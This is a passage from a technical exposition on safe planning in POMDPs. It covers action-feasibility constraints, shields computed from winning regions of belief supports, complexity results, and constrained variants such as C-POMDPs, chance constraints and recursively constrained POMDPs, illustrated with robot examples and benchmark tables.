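The 2013 work adds a faster, relaxed version, which the thesis calls PCVI2. The exact backup chooses a separate continuation for each pair (o, θ), whereas the relaxed backup chooses one continuation for each o and uses it whatever the feasibility reading turns out to be. In the formula, this exchanges a sum and a maximum:

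Σ_o Σ_θ max over α of [ … ] becomes Σ_o max over α of Σ_θ [ … ]

Each next state s′ matches exactly one reading, so the joint indicators for s′ sum to one and the calculation does not depend on θ.

Suppose a robot will get one of two equally likely readings after a move. One plan is worth 10 after the first reading and 2 after the second, and another plan is worth 4 and 6. If the planner can pick a plan after the reading, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. If it has to commit beforehand, the expected value is 6 for the first plan and 5 for the second, so it estimates the value at 6. This estimate is too low because the robot will see the reading before it has to choose.

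The relaxed version divides the number of vector calculations in a point-based solver by |Θ|. The reduction would be far larger in exact value iteration, because the number of observations appears in the exponent of Spaan's formula for the number of candidate vectors. The two-storey maze has four ordinary observations and nine feasibility readings, which give 36 combined observations. From n vectors, one exact step could produce on the order of n³⁶ candidates with the combined observations, but only n⁴ without the feasibility readings. Chanel and Teichteil-Königsbuch describe the relaxed version as exponentially less complex than PCVI.

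The thesis derives the relaxed value as a lower bound on the exact one, but the derivation doesn't account for the placeholder zeros. The relaxed backup no longer has θ, so it cannot exclude plans whose first action will be infeasible. If no reward is negative, a zero is never higher than the true value and the bound holds. If moves have negative rewards, a zero may be better than anything the robot can achieve, and the estimate can be too high. An estimate that is too low or too high can lead the planner to a poor choice among the feasible actions, but not to an infeasible one, because the relaxed version still maximises over A_f(b).

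### Why an ordinary POMDP can express the same problem

An AC-POMDP is equivalent to an ordinary POMDP that gives infeasible actions a reward of minus infinity, as comparing their Bellman equations shows. The ordinary model treats each pair (o, θ) as one observation, with probability p(o | s′, a) · I(θ, s′), so the belief updates are identical. When all states in a belief's support share one feasible action set, any action outside that set has an expected reward of minus infinity and cannot attain the maximum. For actions in the set, the two models have the same rewards, transition probabilities and observation probabilities. Both equations therefore have the same solution, as long as the set is not empty.

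The ordinary model can represent every policy that the AC-POMDP can. The AC-POMDP's explicit structure mainly saves computation, as in the maze. It also reduces the number of vector entries to store, and the modeller doesn't have to tune a penalty or add an extra sensing action for the first step.

Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel adds the example of a zero-sum game in which two players share one reward function, which the first tries to maximise and the second to minimise. A large negative reward deters the first player from an infeasible action but attracts the second to it. The modeller could reverse the sign for the second player's actions, but a Boolean precondition needs no such adjustment because it removes the action before either player evaluates it.

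Another POMDP variant, the mixed-observability MDP, also uses exact sensors to speed up planning. It splits the state into variables the robot observes exactly, such as its height, and hidden variables, and keeps a belief only over the hidden ones. The planner still maximises over all actions. In an AC-POMDP, the exact reading need not identify any state variable, because very different states can have the same feasible actions. The thesis suggests combining the two models for problems that have both kinds of structure.

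### What the restriction guarantees

If the feasibility information is correct, arrives before every choice and never gives an empty set, the robot never takes an action whose precondition is false in its hidden state. This is because the policy chooses each action from θ, the set of actions that are feasible in that state.

This argument doesn't depend on the belief, the transition probabilities, the rewards or the accuracy of the solver. A planner with a bad map may send the coast guard robot back and forth without progress, but each move will still be feasible. This holds only if the program reads θ directly from the sensor when it chooses an action. If it computes A_f(b) from the belief instead, errors in the belief can cause the set to include an infeasible action.

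The robot depends on the signal instead, and a single reading that wrongly lists south as feasible can send it over the cliff. The reading must also stay true until the robot acts. The helicopter from the thesis could pass the check for changing search zones and then sink below 30 metres before it sets off. If the signal is missing, Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues' implementation of PCVI falls back on the some-state rule, and the guarantee no longer applies.

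### When the reading contradicts the belief

The projection fails when no state in the belief support matches the reading. Pr(θ) is then zero, so Bayes' rule would divide by zero. This cannot happen if the model and the reading are correct, because the true state always stays in the support. If it does happen, at least one of the initial belief, the transitions, the observation probabilities or the reading must be wrong.

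Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues propose resetting the belief but do not specify the new one. A natural choice is to spread the probability evenly over all states that match θ. The next action will then be feasible if the reading is correct. However, the robot loses what it had learned about its position, and its new belief may resemble none of those in the solver's sample.

A reset makes matters worse if the reading is wrong. Suppose the robot is on square 2 and is certain of this, but a faulty scan gives {east, south, west}. The reset moves the belief to square 3, where going south may look like a good plan, but the robot is still on square 2 and falls if it goes south. A robot that can safely wait should repeat the scan before it resets its belief.

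A variant of the 2011 method offers some protection here by intersecting the reading with the actions that are feasible in at least one state of the belief support. This changes nothing when the belief and the reading are both correct. In the example, it removes south from the faulty reading and leaves {east, west}, which matches square 2, so the robot neither resets its belief nor falls. If the belief is wrong and the reading is right, the intersection can remove useful actions, but the remaining actions are still feasible.

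A reset catches only complete contradictions between the belief and the reading. Suppose the belief gives 0.99 to square 1 and 0.01 to square 2, while the robot is really on square 4. The reading {east, west} excludes square 1, so the projection raises the probability of square 2 from 0.01 to 1. The belief is now wrong, but no division by zero has occurred to trigger a reset. The only warning is the reading's low probability, 0.01, which a controller could record and treat as a reason to re-examine the belief. The next move is still feasible because it comes from a correct reading, but the plan assumes the wrong location.

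### Empty feasible sets

Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues say the robot cannot observe an empty set of feasible actions, because their planner generates only sets with at least one action. But the robot may still reach a state in which every action is infeasible. The Bellman equation then has no action to maximise over, and the policy prescribes none.

A modeller can prevent empty feasible sets by including an action that is feasible everywhere, such as stopping or hovering, provided it is safe in every state. An aircraft that has to keep moving may have no such action, so its planner would have to avoid in advance the states where the feasible set is empty. One way to do this is to define the maximum over an empty set as minus infinity. Any action that might lead to such a state then has a value of minus infinity, as does any earlier belief from which every feasible action carries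 that risk. An exact planner would avoid these beliefs if a safe alternative existed at the start.

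## Proofs that cover the whole execution

Under the all-states rule, the coast guard robot had no permitted action when its possible squares required different moves. Checking preconditions one step at a time does not prevent such situations, because an action that is harmless by itself may lead to one several steps later. To guarantee safety for a whole execution, a planner has to find these situations in advance and remove the actions that lead to them.

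### A harmless step into a dead end

Suppose a robot starts in room L or room R and does not know which. In both rooms it can look around to identify the room, or enter a one-way tunnel. The tunnel from L ends on ledge L₂, where the only safe move is left, and the tunnel from R ends on ledge R₂, where the only safe move is right. Each safe move leads to the goal. The ledges look the same, and the robot receives no feasibility information there.

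Entering the tunnel is feasible in both rooms, so the all-states rule permits it at the start. A precondition that also checks whether the next state is forbidden permits it too, because neither ledge is forbidden. But a robot that enters without looking arrives with the support {L₂, R₂}, where left is fatal in one state and right in the other, so the all-states rule permits no action. If the two rooms were equally likely and the robot has to move, it falls with probability one half. The support {L₂, R₂} is a dead end because no policy can guarantee a safe arrival from there, even though the robot has not yet fallen.

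A planner that looked two steps ahead would detect the problem. If the tunnel were ten moves long, the planner would have to look more than ten steps ahead, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every planning problem.

The planner therefore has to remove "enter" until the robot has looked. After a look, the support is {L} or {R}. The robot then reaches the ledge with the support {L₂} or {R₂} and can choose the correct direction, although the ledge looks the same as before. This prohibition has to depend on the support, because no precondition on individual states can express it. If the precondition of "enter" is true in both rooms, the all-states rule permits the action before the look. If it is false in room L, the rule forbids the action even after the look has shown that the robot is in L.

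### Reach-avoid requirements and the graph of supports

Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, state the requirement with two sets of states, REACH and AVOID. A policy π is winning from a belief b if it satisfies both of these conditions:

Pr(π enters AVOID from b) = 0 and Pr(π reaches REACH from b) = 1

The first condition, that safety holds with probability one, is a hard constraint. Any execution that enters a forbidden state does so after a finite number of steps, each with positive probability, so if even one such execution were possible, the probability of entering a forbidden state would be above zero. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) therefore treats certainty and probability one as equivalent for safety.

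The second condition is slightly weaker than a hard constraint. If the robot's wheels slip on 10% of its attempts to enter the tunnel, the probability that it slips n times in a row is 0.1ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The robot therefore eventually gets in with probability one, but the model still contains an endless execution in which it slips every time.

To find winning policies, a planner can build a graph whose nodes are belief supports. From each support, every action has one arrow for each observation that might follow, pointing to the updated support. The robot chooses the action but not the observation, so its plan has to work for every arrow of the chosen action. In the example, "look" has two arrows from {L, R}, one to {L} and one to {R}. "Enter" has a single arrow, to {L₂, R₂}.

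Many papers on this graph assume that each state produces one fixed observation. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) describes how to convert models with noisy sensors to this form. Each state is paired with the reading that the sensor gave there, and the pair is treated as a new state. This makes the sensor's randomness part of the transitions, but it multiplies the number of states by the number of readings.

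### The winning region and the derived precondition

The winning region W is the set of supports from which some policy wins. A planner can compute it by starting with a set that is too large and deleting supports. For any candidate set W, the actions that keep the robot inside it are:

A_W(B) = { a : a is in A_f(s) for every s in B, and every possible successor support of B under a is in W }

Assume that the robot can tell when it has reached the goal. The computation then has four steps:

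1. Let W contain every support that has no forbidden state in it.
2. Work out A_W(B) for every support B in W.
3. Delete B if it contains a state from which no sequence of these actions could lead to the goal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The result is a fixed point, so another round would leave it unchanged. In the tunnel example, the first round deletes {L₂, R₂} because no action is feasible in both of its states. The second round removes "enter" from {L, R} because it leads to a support no longer in W. The support {L, R} stays because the robot can still look.

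| Support | Permitted by the all-states rule | Permitted by A_W |
|---|---|---|
| {L, R} | look, enter | look |
| {L} | look, enter | look, enter |
| {R} | look, enter | look, enter |
| {L₂} | left | left |
| {R₂} | right | right |
| {L₂, R₂} | none | outside W |

Step 3 has to examine each state in the support separately. Suppose a door is either stiff or locked, and the robot cannot tell which. A push opens a stiff door half the time and never opens a locked one. The support {stiff, locked} has an arrow to the goal, since a push might open the door, and the support stays the same after each failure. Checking only the supports would lead us to conclude that the robot will get through if it keeps pushing, which is false if the door is locked.

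A policy that wins from a support also wins from every smaller support inside it, because it already works in each of those states. The union of two winning supports, however, may not be winning. In the table, {L₂} and {R₂} are both winning, but their union is not, because they need different actions. Junges and colleagues prove that the union is winning if the same policy wins from both supports.

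A shield is a component that tracks the current support B and, before each choice, removes every action outside A_W(B). The modeller writes the original preconditions and the forbidden states, and the computation derives from them the stricter precondition on supports that the shield enforces. The proof of safety is by induction. If the initial support is in W, every later support is too, because each remaining action keeps the support in W. The support always contains the true state, as under the all-states rule, and no support in W contains a forbidden state, so the robot never enters one. The proof holds however the robot chooses among the remaining actions, so the shield can work with a planner or with a program that is still learning by trial and error.

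### Which model errors the proof survives

Like the support update, the computation uses only the list of possible transitions and observations. A fatal outcome violates the avoid condition whether its probability is 0.5 or 0.0001, because either makes the total probability of a fatal outcome positive. In their 2009 paper, Chatterjee and colleagues express this as a game in which an opponent can pick any outcome the model allows. The robot can stay safe against this opponent exactly when it can stay safe with probability 1 under random outcomes.

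The game cannot prove arrival, because the opponent could make the wheels slip forever. Arrival depends on chance, but not on the exact probabilities. Every state in W has a route to the goal. Suppose that from any state in W, a policy has a probability of at least η of completing such a route within n steps. The probability that the robot has not arrived after k · n steps is then at most (1 − η)^k. With η = 0.01, this is about 37% for k = 100 and 0.004% for k = 1,000. A smaller η makes the robot slower, but the probability still falls to zero as k grows, for any η above zero. By contrast, the region of a shield that tolerates a small probability of violation depends on the exact probabilities.

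Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove that a shield can still be valid when the model used to compute it differs from the real system. If the model and the system have exactly the same possible transitions, a shield for one is also a shield for the other. If the requirement is only to avoid forbidden states, the model must include every real transition but may also include transitions that never occur in reality. The sentence that introduces this second theorem reverses the condition, but the formal definition states it correctly.

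| Error in the model | Avoiding forbidden states | Reaching the goal with probability one |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability for a possible transition | still guaranteed | still guaranteed |
| Extra state in the initial support | still guaranteed | still guaranteed |
| Extra transition that never occurs | still guaranteed | may fail |
| Missing transition that can occur | may fail | may fail |

The first two rows assume that the initial support is in W. An extra transition can keep the robot from arriving if the robot depends on it. For example, if the model wrongly gives a locked door a small chance of opening, the shield may let the robot push it forever. An extra transition can also make the shield too strict. Suppose the model allows for a cross-passage between the tunnels, so that a robot from L might come out on either ledge. Looking no longer helps, so the shield never permits "enter".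 If the passage doesn't exist, the robot stays safe but cannot do its job.

A missing transition is the dangerous case. If the passage exists but the model omits it, a robot from L may come out on R₂ while its support is {L₂}. The shield then permits only left, and the robot falls. Carr and colleagues' theorems assume that the observations are modelled correctly, but errors in the observation model can cause the same problem. If a look sometimes identifies the wrong room but the model gives this zero probability, the update after a wrong look removes the true state from the support.

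For safety, the model should therefore include every outcome that anyone considers possible. This makes the winning region smaller, and with enough added outcomes it may no longer include the start.

### The size of the problem

A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, which is 1,023 for 10 states and about 137 billion for 37. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) gives a method for the work that remains once the graph is available. The method takes quadratic time if the robot's observations include its support, but this is quadratic in the size of a model that is exponentially larger than the original.

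Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger show that deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, both for avoiding forbidden states and for reaching a goal with probability one. This means an algorithm can answer either question in exponential time, but any algorithm will need that long on some problems. If the robot could see its state, both questions would take only polynomial time.

The policy may also need an exponential amount of memory. In an example from the same paper, here with eight loops, a robot enters one of the loops at random and cannot tell which. The loops have 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 squares. Each of eight numbered actions moves the robot forward, but action 1 is fatal on the last square of the first loop, action 2 on the last square of the second, and so on. A "reset" action is safe only on the last square of a loop.

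After 12 steps, the robot could be on the last square of the loop with two squares or the loop with three, so it has to avoid actions 1 and 2. After 9,699,690 steps, the product of the eight loop lengths, it is on the last square of whichever loop it is in. Every numbered action could be fatal, and only "reset" is safe. This is the first step at which "reset" is safe in all eight loops. A safe policy therefore has to count to 9,699,690, although the model has only 79 states.

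In this model, each forward move also returns the robot to the start with probability one half, and the count begins again. In practice, the robot will never reach the critical step. A hard constraint still covers that step, which accounts for much of the effort such proofs require, because the planner has to prepare for every possible history, however improbable.

Allowing a small risk does not make the general problem easier. Finding the highest probability with which a policy can stay safe or reach a goal is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly for all POMDPs. According to the 2009 paper, even approximating that probability is undecidable. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) notes that such questions are undecidable in general even for policies with finite memory. General algorithms do exist for the narrower questions of whether some policy succeeds with probability one and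 whether some policy succeeds with a probability above zero.

### Two ways to compute the region

The problems that engineers face may not resemble the worst cases. Junges and colleagues tested two algorithms on models of moderate size, and both algorithms avoid listing the supports one by one.

The simpler algorithm encodes the whole graph of supports, using one Boolean variable per state that is true if the state is in the current support. It stores the graph as a decision diagram, which saves space by merging identical parts of a large table. The model checker Storm, a program that verifies properties of probabilistic models, then searches the diagram for the largest winning region. In the paper's description, Storm treats each arrow between supports as having a fixed positive probability. Taken literally, this would accept a plan in which the robot pushes a locked door forever. The flaw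 could affect only the guarantee of arrival, not the avoidance of forbidden states.

The other algorithm works on the original states and builds the region up from the goal. It uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The formula describes a policy without memory, which chooses its actions from the latest observation alone. Its variables record which actions the policy may take after each observation, which states it covers, and a number called a rank for each state. The formula requires that:

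- the policy has at least one action for every observation;
- it covers no forbidden state;
- if it covers a state, it also covers every state that its actions could lead to from there;
- every covered state outside the goal has a possible next state with a lower rank.

The ranks guarantee a route to the goal, because a route along which they keep falling cannot loop. The condition applies to each state separately, so the formula rejects the case where the door is locked.

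A policy without memory is often too limited. Junges and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which three short corridors lead south from a long one. The middle corridor ends at the goal and the outer two end in traps, but all three look the same halfway down. A robot that starts at that point must go south if it is in the middle corridor and first go north if it is in an outer one, so no rule based only on the latest observation works in all three.

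The algorithm solves this by reusing earlier results. In the first round, the solver finds a policy that wins from the corners of the long corridor. The algorithm then adds a shortcut, an artificial action that hands control to this policy. Taking the shortcut counts as reaching the goal from states where the policy is known to win and as entering a forbidden state from all others. In the next round, the solver can combine "go north" with the shortcut and win from the outer corridors. The winning region grows until the solver finds nothing to add. To save space, the algorithm stores only the largest winning supports, since all their subsets are winning too.

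Junges and colleagues ran both algorithms on 12 grid problems, using one core of a laptop with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The table gives half of the results.

| Problem | States | Observations | Supports | SAT, first winning policy | SAT, until no further growth | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 4 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | under 1 s | 2 s | 6 s |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | 4 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | under 1 s | 30 s | out of memory |
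| Rocks, 4 × 4 | 331 | 65 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 17 s | 19 s | 400 s |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 816 | 74 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 226 s | 753 s | out of time |
| Evade, 7 × 7 | 8,108 | 4,172 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 576 s | 613 s | out of time |
| Avoid, 7 × 7 | 13,021 | 8,584 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 40 s | 745 s | out of time |

In Obstacle, the robot must cross a grid with traps and observes only whether it is at a trap or an exit. In Rocks, it must find out which rocks are safe to collect. In Evade, it flees a faster opponent, and in Avoid, it keeps its distance from patrols. The SAT algorithm finished all 12 problems, and the decision-diagram version finished three.

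The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. The smaller Obstacle problem has 37 states and over a billion supports, while Rocks on a 4 × 4 grid has 331 states and only about 350,000 supports. All states in a support must agree with the latest observation, so a robot that observes more has fewer supports to consider. The larger Obstacle problem has close to 2⁵⁸ supports, about as many as it would have if 58 of its 65 states gave the same observation.

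These worlds are still small, with grids of at most 8 × 8 squares. In 2025, Carr and colleagues reported building shields for models about 100 times larger by dividing each model into parts.

### Why part of the region is enough

The SAT algorithm may miss winning supports that need policies with more memory than its formula can express. Junges and colleagues report that it found the whole winning region on their problems. They could have confirmed this with the decision-diagram version on at most three problems, because that version did not finish on the others.

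A smaller region W′ is still safe if it has no forbidden states and every support in it has at least one action whose possible successors are all in W′. The induction used only these two facts, so W does not have to be as large as possible. Junges and colleagues call such a region deadlock-free. Every support that the algorithm misses makes the shield stricter, because the shield blocks actions that might lead there.

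In the tunnel example, suppose W′ contains {L, R}, {L}, {L₂} and the goal, but not {R} or {R₂}. This set is not deadlock-free because looking might lead to {R}, which is outside W′. The shield therefore blocks "look" as well as "enter", and the robot has no action at the start. If W′ contains only {L}, {L₂} and the goal, it is deadlock-free. A robot that knows it is in L can use this set safely, but one that does not know its room cannot start.

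An engineer can therefore stop the algorithm after any round and use the region found so far, as long as it includes the initial support. Stopping early can leave less freedom of movement because the region is smaller. For Rocks on the 6 × 6 grid, the region had about 1.8 × 10¹³ supports when the algorithm found its first winning policy and 7.7 × 10²⁵ when it could add no more. A region that is too large can be unsafe. If it included {L₂, R₂}, the shield would permit "enter" at the start, and the robot could be trapped.

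### Staying safe without arriving

A shield for avoidance alone can let a robot get stuck. Suppose the robot can also wait on either ledge. The support {L₂, R₂} is then safe, because the robot can wait there forever, so the avoidance shield permits "enter" at the start. A robot that enters without looking will never fall, but it cannot safely make either move, so it never reaches the goal. A reach-avoid shield still blocks "enter", because no policy can reach the goal safely from that support.

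Even a reach-avoid shield does not ensure that the robot reaches the goal. It keeps a safe route open, but the robot may never take it. In the example, the shield allows the robot to look again after its first look because the support is still {L} or {R}, so a policy that looks forever passes every check.

To rule this out, both papers on shields require the policy to keep trying every permitted action, a condition they call fairness. A policy that gives each permitted action a fixed positive probability meets this condition and reaches the goal with probability one. But the guarantee doesn't limit how long that takes. If the robot enters the tunnel with a probability of 1% at each step, it spends an average of 100 steps in the room. Carr and colleagues found in 2022 that a policy choosing at random among the permitted actions reached the goal only 8% of the time in the Evade problem.

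A better policy may not solve the problem either. Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) consider policies that reach the goal with probability one when every step has a positive cost. In the worst case, even the best of these policies has an expected cost that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the model. For example, the doubly exponential function 2^(2ⁿ) is about 4 billion at n = 5 and 18 billion billion at n = 6.

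A designer who needs a deadline can add it to the requirement, and Carr and colleagues note that shields can also enforce a step limit. In the tunnel example without slipping, a limit of five steps allows three looks before the shield removes "look" and the robot has to enter. If the wheels can slip at the entrance, no limit can be guaranteed, because the robot might slip on every attempt. The designer then has to choose between arriving with probability one at no fixed time and arriving by a deadline with a probability below one.

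## Combining hard constraints with an objective

A winning region often allows several safe policies, and the planner chooses among them by reward or cost. If the safe policies yield very little reward, the designer may prefer to accept some risk. Hard constraints, risk limits and penalties resolve this conflict between safety and reward differently, and an example with a single decision is enough to compare them.

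### One decision in fog

A delivery robot observes whether the weather is clear or foggy, which are equally likely, and then picks a route. The fast route gives a reward of 10 and the slow route gives 4, whether or not the robot breaks a safety rule. The robot breaks the rule with probability 0.2 if it takes the fast route in fog, and never otherwise.

In clear weather the robot always takes the fast route. Its choice in fog depends on the requirement.

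| Requirement | Choice in fog | Expected pay | Violation rate, all runs | Violation rate, foggy runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | slow | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| At most 0.1 expected violations, judged at the start | fast | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Same limit, judged again once the robot sees fog | fast or slow, at even odds | 8.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Penalty below 30 per violation | fast | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
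| Penalty above 30 per violation | slow | 7 | 0 | 0 |

If the limit of 0.1 applies only at the start, the robot may always take the fast route, because the chance of fog is 0.5 and the risk in fog is 0.2, which gives an overall risk of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This average meets the limit because clear runs carry no risk, although the violation rate in fog is twice the limit. If the limit applies again in fog, the robot may take the fast route there with a probability of at most 0.5, which keeps the risk in fog to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. At that maximum, it earns an average of 7 in fog and 8.5 overall.

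With a penalty C, the fast route in fog is worth 10 − 0.2C, which is more than the slow route's 4 when C is below 30. If the reward for the fast route rises from 10 to 20, the threshold rises to 80. With a penalty of 50, the robot would then switch from the slow route to the fast one. The hard constraint and the two limits allow the same risk at either reward.

### Limits on expected cost

The second row of the table is a constrained POMDP, or C-POMDP. It adds a cost C(s, a) to the POMDP and a limit ĉ on the expected total:

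maximise V_R(b₀) subject to V_C(b₀) ≤ ĉ, where V_C(b₀) = E[ Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ]

V_R is the expected reward and b₀ is the starting belief. The best policy may have to choose at random. If the limit in the fog case were 0.05, a deterministic robot would have to take the slow route in fog and earn 7, while a robot that tossed a coin to choose its route would meet the limit exactly and earn 8.5.

An early solution method comes from Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008), in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*. They minimise one cost while limiting another, and their examples include bridge maintenance with a limit on the probability of structural failure. Each plan carries two α-vectors, v_r for the cost to be minimised and v_c for the limited cost. With a limit α, the value of a belief is:

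v(b) = min { b · v_r : b · v_c ≤ α }

A solver also has to discard plans that are never the best choice. In an ordinary POMDP, it can use a linear program to look for a belief at which a plan is better than every other plan. With a hard constraint, each of the other plans matters only at beliefs where it satisfies the limit. The program therefore needs a binary variable for each of them, which makes it a mixed-integer program and usually much harder to solve.

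Ho and colleagues note that this method does not find optimal policies. One reason is that it deletes any plan whose cost is over the limit at every belief. If the limit is 0.1, for example, the method deletes a plan that has a cost of 0.2 at every belief, even though a policy that used it in only half of all runs would meet the limit.

Isom and colleagues' numerical example also needs careful reading. A sensor watches a process that has a 1% chance of changing at each step, and the planner has to raise an alarm soon after the change. At most 20% of alarms may be false. The reported policy raises the alarm once the probability that the process has changed passes 0.40, with an expected delay of about four steps. Isom and colleagues compare it favourably with a conservative rule that waits until that probability reaches 0.80.

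But they ran only four rounds of dynamic programming, and over a longer run the 0.40 threshold breaks the limit. The most informative reading in the example is four times as likely after the change as before it. If the belief is just below 0.40, one such reading can raise it to at most about 0.73, so at least 27% of the alarms would be false.

### Limits on the probability of a violation

An expected-cost limit can count every violation, whereas a chance constraint depends only on whether a run contains any. If 2% of runs have ten collisions each and the rest have none, the expected number of collisions per run is 0.2, but the probability that a run has a collision is 0.02.

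Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) developed a planner for chance-constrained POMDPs, called RAO*. It limits the execution risk, which is the probability that a policy violates the constraint at any time from now on:

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) Σ_o p_safe(o | b, a) er(b′_safe)

Here r(b) is the probability that the robot is violating the constraint now. The label "safe" means that the planner computes the observation probabilities and the next belief assuming that no violation has occurred so far. If each of 20 steps has a 1% risk of violation, given no earlier violation, the execution risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

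RAO* speeds up its search by removing actions that fail a feasibility test. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, point out that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for satisfying the chance constraint, so the planner has to check the remaining actions again.

Their more basic objection is that a chance constraint averages over future observations. In the fog case, a risk of 0.2 in fog and none in clear weather counts the same as a risk of 0.1 in all weather. They say RAO* partly corrects this by enforcing the constraint from every non-terminal belief in the search tree.

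Zhitnikov and Indelman's own constraint requires that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the robot receives observations that keep its estimated probability of being safe at or above δ at every step. Suppose δ is 0.9 and fog occurs half the time. A policy that takes the fast route in fog leaves the robot only 80% sure of being safe there, so the policy is acceptable only if ε is at least 0.5. Setting ε to 0.1 rules it out but still allows a route with a risk of 0.1 in all weather.

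### When good luck pays for bad

Ho and colleagues illustrate the effect of averaging with a rover in a cave. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks causes damage of 10. The expected damage may not exceed 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so a "rocky" reading raises the expected damage in tunnel A to 8, and a "not rocky" reading lowers it to 2. Both readings are equally likely, so a rover that enters tunnel A whatever it reads has an expected damage of exactly 5 and meets the limit.

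In the simplified version that Ho and colleagues analyse, this policy earns 12 and is optimal. Half the time, the rover reads "rocky" and drives into tunnel A, although it could still take tunnel B and stay within the limit. They call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". The policy is optimal by the C-POMDP's definition, so a better solver would not prevent this behaviour.

The underlying cause is the loss of optimal substructure, which means that the parts of an optimal solution are themselves optimal solutions to smaller problems. The Bellman equation depends on this property. In the cave, the rover cannot choose its action after "rocky" from that belief alone, because the right choice also depends on the cost of only 2 that it would have incurred after "not rocky".

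Replanning doesn't help much either. A rover that replans after "rocky", with a fresh limit of 5, switches to tunnel B. But the first plan was only worth choosing because the rover would follow it into tunnel A. Ho and colleagues point out that a rover earns 10 by committing to B from the start, which is more than it earns by starting on the first plan and then switching to B.

Their repair, the recursively constrained POMDP (RC-POMDP), applies the limit after every history h_t of actions and observations:

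W(h_t) + γ^t V_C(b_t) ≤ ĉ

W(h_t) is the expected cost so far, and V_C(b_t) is the expected cost still to come. The planner can keep track of what remains as a budget d, which starts at ĉ and changes after each action:

d(h_{t+1}) = ( d(h_t) − C(b_t, a_t) ) / γ

After "rocky", the rover has a budget of 5 and entering tunnel A would use 8, so the planner rules it out. After "not rocky", entering would use 2, so the rover may go in.

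Ho and colleagues prove that an RC-POMDP has a deterministic optimal policy whenever some policy meets the constraints, and that optimal substructure returns if the planner treats the belief and the remaining budget together as the state. In the fog case, their rule gives 7 rather than the 8.5 in the table. The coin-tossing robot meets the limit before the toss, when its expected violation is 0.1, but if the toss selects "fast", its expected violation rises to 0.2. Because the drawn action is part of the history, the limit applies again after the toss, so every action that a policy might draw has to be acceptable by itself.

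Ho and colleagues' planner for this problem, ARCS, stores a separate budget for each history. They compared it with several C-POMDP solvers, including CGCP, which the table shows both with a fixed policy and with replanning at every step. Each cell gives the violation rate and the average reward.

| Problem | CGCP | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave, simplified | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
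| Tiger | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | 0%, −5.75 |
| Rock sampling (4,4) | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| Rock sampling (5,7) | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| Rock sampling (7,8) | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |
| Tunnels | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |

A violation here is a run in which the budget d drops below zero. CGCP does not try to prevent this, so its high violation rates reflect how often the two formulations disagree rather than a fault in the solver. Under the stricter rule, ARCS loses almost no reward on one rock-sampling problem and about 40% on another. Some of that loss may come from the planner rather than the rule. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, so that it had no effect, ARCS reached 15.3 on the (5,7) problem after 1,000 seconds, while CGCP reached 24.0. ARCS may also run forever without finding a policy, but any policy it does return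 meets the constraints.

An RC-POMDP still permits harm. If the rover believes a tunnel is rocky with probability 0.4, the expected damage is 4, which is below the limit of 5, so the rover may go in. In 40% of such runs, the actual damage is 10, twice the limit.

Under the recursive limit, a robot can also get more reward by avoiding information. Suppose the delivery robot now sees the weather only if it chooses to look. If it looks and finds fog, the limit of 0.1 rules out the fast route, so looking has an expected reward of 7. If it doesn't look, the fast route has an expected violation of 0.1, which is allowed, and the robot gets a reward of 10. A planner that maximises reward under this limit will therefore choose not to look. Under a hard constraint it would look, because a robot that hasn't checked for fog may only take the slow route, which has a reward of 4.

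### Limits on every belief

In *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018) apply the safety constraint to the robot's belief. A belief is safe if it assigns a probability below δ₂ to unsafe states, and it is a goal belief if it assigns a probability above 1 − δ₁ to goal states. A valid policy must reach a goal belief by passing only through safe beliefs, whatever the robot observes.

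In their example, a robot can pick up a cup with either hand. The left hand succeeds with probability 0.9 and the right with 0.85, and each hits the shelf with probability 0.1. The robot must end up more than 80% sure that it has the cup, and its belief in a collision must stay below 20%. If it uses its left hand and then sees no cup in it, its belief in a collision rises to 28%, so only the right hand is valid. A planner with a reward R for success and a penalty P for a collision compares 0.9R − 0.1P with 0.85R − 0.1P. It picks the left hand for all positive R and P, so no choice of R and P reproduces the requirement. A C-POMDP with a limit of 0.2 also picks the left hand.

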